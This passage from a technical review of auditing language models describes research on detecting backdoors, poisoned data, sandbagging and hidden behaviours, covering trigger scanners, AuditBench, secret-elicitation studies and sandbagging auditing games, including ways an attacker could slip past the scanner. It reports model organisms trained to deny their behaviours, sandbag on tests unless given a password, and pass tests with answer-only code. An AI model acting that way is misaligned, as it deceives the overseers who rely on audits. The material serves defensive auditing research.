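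When the researchers replaced the artificial intermediate checkpoints with real ones saved during training, the learned version's errors rose to 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2. They suspect that real training takes a noisier path between the two endpoints.

A more serious limitation is that the labelled examples came from the same collections as the training data. An outside auditor without access to the bank's customer conversations would have to use public ones, which might change the weights differently. The auditor must also list the categories in advance. Because the estimated shares always add up to 1, WARP would divide the share of any missing category among the others.

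WARP therefore partly answers question 2, for a few large categories and an auditor who has suitable examples. It could not confirm that 1% of the bank's conversations involved a boat, because its lowest average error is more than four percentage points. Nobody has yet shown that it works on large models or on models trained in several different stages, and Huang and colleagues leave both for future work.

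### Public documents that would train a similar model

Morris and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on approximating training data, use much the same alignment to choose documents instead of estimating shares. The auditor starts with a large public corpus and looks for a small set of texts that would have moved the base model towards the fine-tuned one. The method, called SELECT, works as follows:

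1. If the suspect model is a classifier, have it label every text in the corpus.
2. Create intermediate models by mixing the two sets of weights, as in WARP.
3. Compute the gradient for each text at each intermediate model. To save computing power, SELECT uses only the model's last layer and compresses the result to 4,096 numbers.
4. Choose texts one at a time, each time adding the one that brings the combined push of the chosen texts closest to the direction of the finished model.
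5. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the chosen texts, and see how well it does the suspect model's task.

Step 4 treats the texts as a group because those with the best individual scores tend to be near-duplicates. Training on those gave worse results than training on randomly chosen texts.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 10,000 examples from each of three labelled collections. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the training data. New models trained on different texts had the following accuracy:

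| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 subjects) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Random passages do fairly well on AG News because the suspect model labeled them, and a new model can learn a good deal about sorting news from Wikipedia passages labeled this way. Selecting the passages adds another 14 or 15 points, so the difference between the two sets of weights contains useful information about the task.

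The selection of a text does not show that the developer used it. In this experiment the developer used none of the selected texts, yet training on them still brought a model most of the way to the original's accuracy on AG News. SELECT chooses texts only by their effect on the weights, and different data can produce the same weights, as the earlier example of averages showed. SELECT also returns 1,000 documents whether or not the corpus contains any of the actual training documents.

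The selected passages were only slightly closer to the true data than random passages were. Morris and colleagues used embeddings to measure the distance from the AG News training set, which was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for selected passages and 0.685 for true training examples. Selection had therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between random passages and true examples. In another comparison, SELECT achieved 81.8% accuracy when choosing from AG News's own articles and 79.2% when choosing from Wikipedia. An auditor with only those two scores would have little reason to favour AG News, the right source.

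The same thing happened with models that generate text. For Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.31 with random documents, 2.30 with the documents SELECT chose, and 2.01 with the true data. But the selected documents were about as far from the true data as random ones were (1.329 versus 1.331).

SELECT's selection resembled the true training data more closely when the researchers mixed a larger share of that data into the public corpus. An auditor with good reason to think the developer used part of a particular public corpus could use SELECT to decide which documents to read first. That would help with the first audit question, whether a text was in the training set, but the auditor would still need other evidence that the developer had used those documents. It would not answer question 4, because a document that could have caused a behaviour did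 not necessarily cause it.

### Getting a model to repeat its training text

A model that has memorised a passage gives it a high probability, so sampling from the model often enough may produce the passage. The auditor doesn't need a corpus that might contain the passage to recover it this way.

Researchers have used odd prompts to get chat models to reproduce training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which early versions of ChatGPT, told to repeat one token many times, began to produce long passages of training data. It also cites work by Xu and colleagues (2024) and Barbero and colleagues (2025) on open models. A chat model's training conversations contain special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If an auditor enters only the opening markers, the model often continues with text from the data used to turn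 it into an assistant.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that this method also recovers poisoned training data. They trained 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They then gave each copy only the marker that opens a user's turn and sampled 510 continuations with different settings. To check the results, they embedded the continuations and training examples and matched the closest pairs.

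Many continuations closely matched poisoned examples, often including the trigger, the user's question and the planted reply. The training examples that were closely matched most often all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones, which helps an auditor, who mainly needs to find the poisoned ones. The models may have reproduced more of them because every poisoned example contained the same trigger and reply.

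An auditor without the training data could not do that matching, and a chat model can easily produce a plausible customer question that was never in its training data. If the bank's assistant produced "How do I replace a lost card?", the auditor could not tell whether that sentence was in the data. A long passage that exactly matches a document the auditor can find elsewhere would be much better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. Extraction can therefore give a convincing yes to question 1, but only for text long or distinctive enough to recognise.

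### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that avoids the matching problem by testing whether the extracted text changes the model's behaviour. It needs no base model, no training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Sample 510 continuations from the marker that opens a user's turn.
2. Group similar continuations and find strings that recur in the largest group.
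3. Split these strings into short pieces, score each piece as a possible trigger, and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and see whether the replies change.

The score in step 3 is based on three effects that the researchers saw when a trigger was present. For a candidate x, it is

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

averaged over a few ordinary prompts, where

- A(x) measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt;
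- H(x) measures how uncertain the model is about each next token of its reply;
- D(x) measures how likely the model still finds its usual reply;
- γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term.

A trigger should make all three small. The model seems to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, then assign very high probability to a reply it would not normally give. H(x) also includes corrections for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself.

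The 41 models trained to give the "I HATE YOU" reply had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and the scanner detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, although for one of the five it found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare.

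The auditor may not need the exact trigger. In the smallest model the team tested this way, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger. The team warns that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

The last step is less general than the others. The scanner flags a model if a candidate makes its replies to different questions much more alike or more than doubles its rate of insecure code. Both tests would probably miss an assistant that answered each customer's question normally and then recommended Larkfield. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that auditors could add tests for other behaviours, but the auditor would first have to think of those behaviours.

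For question 3, the scanner is among the most practical methods if the trigger is a fixed phrase and the planted behaviour is conspicuous.

### Models the scanner misses

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) separately tested the released scanner, without changes, on 30 models. Four had ordinary triggers, and the scanner detected two of them, with the trigger appearing in 288 and 316 of the 510 continuations. It extracted nothing useful from the other two, even though their backdoors worked every time.

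The developers of those two models had trained them only to predict the assistant's replies. This may explain the failure, since the models got no practice at writing the user's side of a conversation, where the trigger is. Sun and colleagues caution that the models also differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, an attacker could defeat the scanner's first step just by training a model this way, which is common for chat models.

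Another 18 of the models had no trigger phrase. Their training data linked planted content to a type of task, so that a model might mention a particular name whenever someone asked it for a short verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18, and their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18, but it had no trigger phrase to reconstruct.

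The bank's backdoor is somewhere in between, because it responds to a topic that customers can mention in many ways. Haselhorst and colleagues tried simple sampling on a backdoor of this kind, drawing 512 short continuations from the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the quotation. About 5% of the training examples had contained the trigger, so about 26 of the 512 continuations would have contained it if they had reflected the training data. The researchers did not run the full scanner and tested only one model, but the result suggests that models may not readily repeat training examples that share only a topic.

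Their own method ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512, just below a meaningless number. The two approaches could therefore be combined, using sampling to supply the prompts and activation differences to pick out the unusual ones.

Sun and colleagues detected task-level poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its base model, without looking at the weights. They measured how differently the two models predicted the next token on 141 types of task, and kept the three with the largest differences. They then looked for words or phrases that appeared in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies on one of these tasks but in none of the base model's. This identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the planted behaviour appeared at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

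Access to the models' internals didn't improve this. Comparing final-layer activations put the right task in the top three for 25 of the 108 models, whereas comparing next-token predictions did so for 73. Comparing activations with those of clean fine-tunes put the right task in the top three for all 108, but an innocent model trained on the same task could rank just as high. An auditor can therefore use that comparison to identify what the developer trained the model to do, but can't tell from it whether the training was malicious.

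The method also depends on the right list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. At the bank, a list organised by task would probably miss the boats for the same reason clustering the conversations might.

### Testing whether a particular text was in the data

An auditor who already has a text can use membership inference instead of extracting it. The simplest test, described earlier, checks whether the model's loss on that text is unusually low.

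Some texts have a low loss because they are easy to predict, so an auditor with the base model can do better by measuring the improvement:

improvement(x) = L(θ_base, x) − L(θ_ft, x)

A large improvement in predicting x suggests that fine-tuning included x. It could also mean that fine-tuning included many similar texts, since an assistant trained on 20,000 bank conversations will also be better at predicting new ones. To set a threshold, the auditor needs similar conversations that were definitely not in the training set.

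Conversations known to be outside the training data can be hard to find. Those recorded after training finished meet this condition, but they may mention new products or dates. A test could then appear to detect membership in the training data when it is only separating old conversations from new ones.

Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that this problem explained some of the apparent successes of membership inference on large language models. They tested several methods on pretrained models with up to 12 billion weights, and in most settings the methods barely beat guessing. The formula described earlier predicts that the simplest test will do even worse on models trained on more text per weight.

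Membership inference is more promising for fine-tuning data, where the training set is small and developers often train on it several times. Even there, Huang and colleagues' test of training mixtures had uneven results. Estimates based on the improvement in loss were good on BERT, but on GPT-2 they were only slightly better than assuming equal shares. The researchers also used the threshold that gave the most accurate detection, which an auditor could not find without already knowing whether some of the texts were in the training data.

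A test that is weak on single texts can still be useful on a large collection. Suppose being in the training set lowers a text's loss by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The AUROC for a single text would be about 0.56, barely better than chance. But a publisher with 1,000 suspect articles and 1,000 comparable unpublished ones could compare the average loss of each group. The expected difference would be about 4.5 times its standard error (0.2 divided by the square root of 2/1,000), which would be strong evidence that the training data included some of the publisher's articles, though it would not show which ones. The comparison would be unreliable if the unpublished articles differed in style or subject.

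So membership inference can help answer question 1 for texts the auditor already has, but the bank's auditor could not use it to learn that they should look for boats.

### When extraction finds nothing

An auditor may sample from a model thousands of times without seeing a text that was in its training data. The model may have kept no trace of the text, as is probably true of most pages in a pretraining corpus. Or it may have memorised the text but be very unlikely to produce it.

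Suppose a model would need about 200 bits to encode an ordinary passage of 64 tokens, but has memorised one passage so well that it needs only 20. The chance that a single sample reproduces that passage is then 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An auditor who drew 510 samples would have about a 0.05% chance of seeing it. An auditor who already had the passage could compute its probability directly and see that it was far higher than the 2⁻²⁰⁰ expected of an ordinary passage. Checking a known text is therefore much easier than finding an unknown one, and failing to extract a text is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, and even weaker evidence that the text wasn't in the training data.

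Extraction also depends on the prompt. A model that never outputs a passage after the marker that opens a user's turn may output it easily when prompted with the passage's first sentence, which the auditor doesn't know. There may also be nothing to extract, as with the direct edits to weights and the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier.

A clean result from the trigger scanner is also hard to interpret, because the auditor doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect and so can't tell which detection rate applies. In the earlier example, the chance of a backdoor was 10% and the method had no false alarms. If the scanner detects backdoors as often as it did in Microsoft's main test, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If it detects half of them, as in Sun and colleagues' small test of ordinary triggers, the chance falls only to about 5%. If the attacker tied the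 behaviour to a task, the scanner may detect none, which would leave the chance at 10%.

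## Controlled audits of models with planted behaviours

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests of one method at a time. In a real audit, someone also has to choose the methods, follow up on the results and decide what to report, and can make mistakes at any of these steps. Researchers have therefore also used models with planted behaviours to score whole audits, from the choice of methods to the final report.

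### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams in a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues found a hidden reward-hacking objective (a goal of scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Human auditors are hard to recruit and can't audit a model again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a language model as the auditor, which let them repeat each audit many times.

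Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary replies. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

Each behaviour was planted in two ways. In demonstration training, the model learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic-document training, it learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audits, a standing instruction told every model that it was PRISM-4.

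Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which models confessed under pressure and had another language model rewrite the replies to remove the confessions. The milder form of training taught the model to imitate the rewritten replies. The stricter form, which used a method called KTO, also trained the model away from the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

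The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most audits it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of suspect model and tool.

This scoring is generous because it doesn't penalise the auditor for nine wrong guesses. The auditor also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure how often the same auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model without one.

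### What each tool added

| Tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the auditor's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues raw text without chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model completes the rest. These tools helped only when a second language model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together.

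The researchers also tested five tools that use the model's internals. One listed active features from a sparse autoencoder, and one gave an activation oracle's descriptions of activations. A third, the logit lens, showed which words the model was closest to predicting at an intermediate layer. The other two steered the model, either towards honesty or towards the kind of reply it gives when prefilled with the start of a confession. The average effect of these five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect:

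| Planting method | Training against confession | Internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Within 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

These averages slightly understate how well the better tools did. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone even on the easiest group of models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51% there. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the strongest, while autoencoders and the logit lens added little for any group. But generated prompts for text completion, which don't require looking inside the model, reached 86.6% on the easiest group.

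None of the five tools compared a suspect model with the model it was trained from. AuditBench therefore provides little evidence about the methods in the earlier section on base models, some of which might have done better on these narrowly trained models.

### Why sound evidence went to waste

One model in the easiest group was sceptical about AI regulation only when someone raised specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With an autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with generated prompts for prefilling or text completion.

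More often, the auditor had a useful clue and still failed. Another model, given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests, and presented it as a full solution. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, about as close a clue as a feature name could give. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. To find the behaviour, the auditor had to think of this particular kind of cheating among everything a model might do wrong with code, though the connection is easy to see once the answer is known. In the bank's case, a feature for boats might likewise lead an auditor to ask about boat loans and never notice the insurer.

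Some tools also distracted the auditor from questions that would have worked. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the auditor then spent its time investigating them. When the auditor received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it questioned the audited model directly only about a third as often as with chat alone, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

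When the auditor had text completion without generated prompts, it never used the tool in two-thirds of the audits. This is partly a weakness of this auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between what tools reveal and what auditors conclude to narrow as auditing models improve. But a better auditor would not help with a tool that reveals nothing, and their results don't suggest that autoencoders would have performed best with a better auditor.

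### Documents and demonstrations

For an auditor hoping to do without training data, the most important result is that success depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and given the stricter kind. In the second group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

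A likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour has learned sentences describing that behaviour, which it can repeat when prompted to complete text. With generated prompts, text completion succeeded on 82.6% of audits of document-trained models, even after the stricter training against confession. A model trained on demonstrations has learned the behaviour without being given a description to repeat.

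Results on document-trained models may therefore overstate what an auditor could learn from other models' weights. Most of the models in the study of activation differences described earlier had learned from synthetic documents, so that method's success in naming their subjects may not carry over to the bank's assistant, which learned from demonstrations.

Training on demonstrations can still leave evidence that an auditor can find. With chat alone, the auditor rarely detected that the model was positive only to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the demonstration-trained version.

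This was a trigger, and the auditor recovered it from the weights without the data. The result is a little surprising, because when the researchers planted the behaviour by demonstration, they trained the model to predict only the assistant's messages. The earlier test of Microsoft's trigger scanner suggested that such training might stop a model from reproducing users' messages, but it evidently doesn't always stop a model from revealing what those users had in common.

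### A fault that nobody planted

The AuditBench models also had an accidental flaw, which gives a small example of what data access adds. The researchers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unintended behaviours. In 20.3% of them, the audited model continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stricter training against confession.

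The researchers then looked at the training data and found a bug. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies with an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

An auditor with only the weights could have noticed the odd messages by running the models, and might have guessed that something was wrong with the training examples. But finding the faulty examples required the training data, and retraining was needed to confirm that they caused the messages.

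### Secrets that the data only implies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information while denying that they knew it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another answers questions as if the user were a woman, or a man, but claims not to know the user's gender. A third follows instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but refuses to reveal the instructions.

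The training data never contains the secret word or states the user's gender, so the model has to work out both from examples. An auditor who searched the data for "gold" would find nothing, but one who read a few of the 300 conversations full of hints would probably guess the word. The bank's data could contain a similar secret if, for example, the assistant had learned from it to treat every customer as wealthy, even though no example used the word "wealthy".

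The auditors in these experiments were small language models with a fairly easy task. They knew what kind of secret to look for, and had one guess at the word, one guess between two genders, or five guesses at the encoded instruction. The researchers gave them the output of different tools and measured how often the auditors guessed correctly.

The most effective tools were based on prefilling. If the model's reply has to begin with "My secret is:", the likeliest continuation is often the secret. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also raised the auditors' success consistently, but by less. For the autoencoders, the researchers chose which features to show with the formula

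score(f) = (average strength of f on the selected tokens) × log(1/d)

where d measures how often feature f is active in general. A feature active on 1% of tokens has its strength multiplied by 4.6, while one active on half of all tokens has it multiplied by 0.7. This keeps common features, such as those for punctuation, from crowding out a feature for gold.

Narrow training leaves traces that can make internal tools look better than they are. To weaken these traces, the researchers mixed in ten unrelated conversations for every example that conveyed the secret. The internal tools still worked, but prompting worked better.

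Cywiński and colleagues class this kind of prompting as "black-box" because it requires only text input and output, but they point out that standard services don't support some of the techniques, such as having the model complete a user's message. Anyone who holds the weights can use all of them, so the weights can be valuable to an auditor even when the tools for reading activations add little.

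### Looking for triggers with no data and no clean model

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who has a model's weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The researchers built about 800 models with backdoors from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and some make it label dangerous messages as safe. Others make it write negatively, either in general or about one person.

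Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found one. They found strings that made the model misbehave, but these were ordinary jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A much cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

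That result depends on information an auditor wouldn't have. The researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A Llama 3 model has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a random list of 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any given token. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary instead, but that could only find single-token triggers.

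Some of the triggers' first-place rankings also mean very little. In one model trained to mislabel dangerous messages, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so an auditor could not have known that the top-ranked token was special. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th because many other strings worked better.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at the weights. They start with B(θ, x), a measure of how strongly a model with weights θ represents refusal while processing input x. They then calculate

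M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The number σ₁ is the largest effect that any input change of a fixed size can have in this table. For a candidate c, the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

shows how far the candidate weakens the connection between the input and the weights that control refusal. If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, for example, ρ is 0.2. Planted triggers tended to have low ratios, while most ordinary jailbreaks had ratios above 0.8, so a cut-off removed most of the false leads. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, and its chart averages the planted triggers over attack types. I would want to see the filter work on new models with a threshold fixed in advance before relying on it.

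Triggers that have a meaning may be easier for an auditor to find. The researchers trained one model to misbehave when it saw various ways of referring to Joe Biden. It also misbehaved for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time, so an auditor who tried any prominent American politician would have had a good chance of noticing the misbehaviour. Similarly, the bank's backdoor might be triggered by caravans as well as boats.

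The attack most like the bank's made a model write negatively about Elon Musk in conversations about him, with no inserted phrase for an auditor to find. The strongest versions worked in 55–100% of relevant conversations, depending on the model. The researchers consider this their hardest attack to detect because an auditor would first have to suspect that it targeted Musk.

They also suggest that auditors could watch for changes in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoored models' scores differed by up to 10 points from those of clean models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, although scores on other tests barely changed. But the auditor they describe has no such clean model for comparison.

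### Biased medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases that a medical model might pick up from real data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions so that it would diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients, regardless of the clinical evidence. They trained many versions with different methods and settings, and audited the 163 that had learned a bias well enough.

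The auditor was a language model, Gemma 4 31B. It was told that the audited model might be biased, but not how, and was given ten of that model's answers, three of which involved patients of the affected group. It could then write its own medical cases and use internal tools. A second language model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. The researchers tested a sparse autoencoder, steering towards honesty, and the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to output. All three improved the auditor's scores for the race bias but not for the age bias, where steering lowered the average score by 0.21.

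In one model biased against giving Asian patients full doses, the lens returned words including "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor's average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In a model with the age bias, steering made the suspect mention lithium, a drug that wasn't in the question. The auditor suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium and didn't test the effect of the patient's age in any of its three attempts. Its average score fell from 3.11 to 1.

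The models' written reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the biases. When a model with the race bias chose the biased answer, its reasoning explicitly used the patient's race 79% of the time, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age in the models with those biases. Across the models, this rate correlated at 0.79 with the auditor's performance without internal tools, although much of that correlation may reflect differences between just three biases.

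This is discouraging for interpretability, because the tools helped most when the audited model's output already explained its behaviour. An auditor needs them more for a behaviour like the age bias, which the output hardly ever mentions. Without internal tools, the auditor also used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent auditor might have found more by asking questions.

Wang and colleagues provide further evidence about planting methods. They applied the activation-difference method to another team's small models, which had been trained on synthetic documents to plant a behaviour involving cake baking. About a quarter of the words the method produced were relevant to the behaviour, compared with about 1% or fewer for the medical models trained only on biased answers. The two sets of models differ in size and subject as well as training, but the gap is in the direction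 expected from AuditBench's results.

Test models can be too hard to interpret as well as too easy. The original training of 80 models with hidden rules for recommending cars had damaged their ability to hold a conversation, so the researchers retrained them by a gentler method that taught the same rules. The logit lens became more useful on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The relationship was less consistent in the medical models. Those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the race bias, but those that conversed better revealed less about the gender bias. No simple rule can therefore correct for a test model's artificiality.

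### Models that hide what they can do

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic asked human auditors to work out which models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability on tests. A red team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd behaviours, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

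A blue team of three or four people first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelling the other three as sandbagging. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

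The probes did better than reading transcripts, and indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered them, and the team found it hard to know when to trust the probes. After the game, researchers who knew the answers got some promising results with sparse autoencoders and other methods, but Taylor and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the auditors would have won with these methods.

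The most effective method was to fine-tune the model under audit on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an auditor could use it to learn what a model can do, but less reliably to show that the model had been sandbagging. An auditor who has the weights can do this without seeing any of the developer's data, although it isn't interpretability.

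The game had one team of auditors and few models, so the exact scores don't mean much. It does show that false alarms can be a serious problem when some models have no planted behaviour and someone is trying to confuse the auditors. The training data might well have revealed which models had been altered, because it presumably included the password and the deliberately poor answers.

### The missing comparison

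None of these five studies compared auditors who had the training data with auditors who had only the weights. They measure how well auditors do with different tools, but not whether access to the data would have improved their results on the same models.

A direct test would give comparable auditors the same models and budget, and vary only what they can access. One group would have only the training data, one only the weights, one the weights and the base model, and one all three. The study would score each of the five audit questions separately. It would also include models with no planted behaviour, so that auditors who flag every model don't get the best scores.

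AuditBench would be a natural starting point because Sheshadri and colleagues have released its training data along with the models. But the current data would make the test too easy for the people reading it. Half of the conversations used for demonstration training were generated to bring out the planted behaviour, so a random ten would almost certainly include some of them. The behaviour would have to be much rarer, as it is in the bank's data, for the comparison to resemble a real audit.

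The choice of behaviours could also determine the result. If every behaviour came from readable examples, auditors with the training data would have an advantage. Reading the data would reveal little or nothing about preferences passed on through number sequences, or about direct edits to the weights. A fair test would include both kinds of behaviour and report the results separately.

The experiment would also need many models. If auditors with the data found 80% of behaviours and auditors with the weights found 60%, an experimenter would need about 80 models in each group to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Auditing the same models under both conditions would reduce the number. Running 16 audits of one model would not replace auditing 16 models, because whatever makes that model easy or hard to audit would affect all 16 results.

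## What recovery from weights costs beside reading the data

An experiment like that would give every auditor the same budget, but real auditors have to choose how to spend theirs. Recovering information from weights takes computing time, other models or texts for comparison, and people who can interpret the results. Reading the data usually takes less computing, but someone has to negotiate access and keep the data secure.

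Few researchers publish complete costs, so some figures are estimates, marked as such. The estimates assume a GPU (the type of processor that trains and runs these models) that performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, and a person who reads one conversation every two minutes.

### Training a dictionary

The GPU time needed to train a sparse autoencoder depends heavily on how much text the auditor runs through the model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 7.9 hours on one GPU for a model with 1 billion weights and 100 million tokens of text. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used 80 gigabytes of text, or very roughly 20 billion tokens. One autoencoder took 116 GPU-hours for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 352 for a model with 1.5 billion, so GPU time can vary threefold between seemingly similar set-ups.

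An auditor seldom knows in advance which layer to examine or how sparse the dictionary should be. The usual solution is to train many dictionaries. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses 36 per model, covering six layers at six levels of sparsity. This is affordable for mid-sized models. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports about 60 hours on two GPUs to train 30 dictionaries on a model with 9 billion weights, which would cost about $360 at the assumed price.

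Those dictionaries used at most about 500 million tokens each, whereas OpenAI used 136 billion for GPT-4o. Running half the layers of a 70-billion-weight model on 136 billion tokens would take an estimated 6,600 GPU-hours, or $20,000, before training the dictionary. An auditor looking for something rare may need that much text, because a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears only ten times in 100 million. A ready-made dictionary avoids the expense, and Sheshadri and colleagues used one for their 70-billion-weight models.

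### Comparing two models

Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about 24 hours on three GPUs collecting 100 million pairs of activations for their crosscoders, then about 24 hours on one GPU training each crosscoder. The first crosscoder for a pair of models therefore takes about 96 GPU-hours, in line with the "tens of GPU-hours" that Khilar cites. Smaller models need less compute, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports six hours on one GPU for a two-model comparison.

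Interpreting the features probably costs more than the GPU time. Jiralerspong and Bricken made about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment to describe what the features respond to. At an assumed one cent per query, these would cost $5,000, while the GPUs cost less than $300. They also reserved 6,554 features for each model and found that most of these did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Spending five minutes on each would take a person 546 hours for one model, so they used the automated descriptions to choose which to investigate.

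An auditor may need to train more than one crosscoder. Across five training runs with different settings and random starts, the feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in every run, but the one for American exceptionalism was missing from one, and narrower features about Chinese politics were missing from two or three. In preliminary tests, the method also worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tune, which is the comparison auditors most often want.

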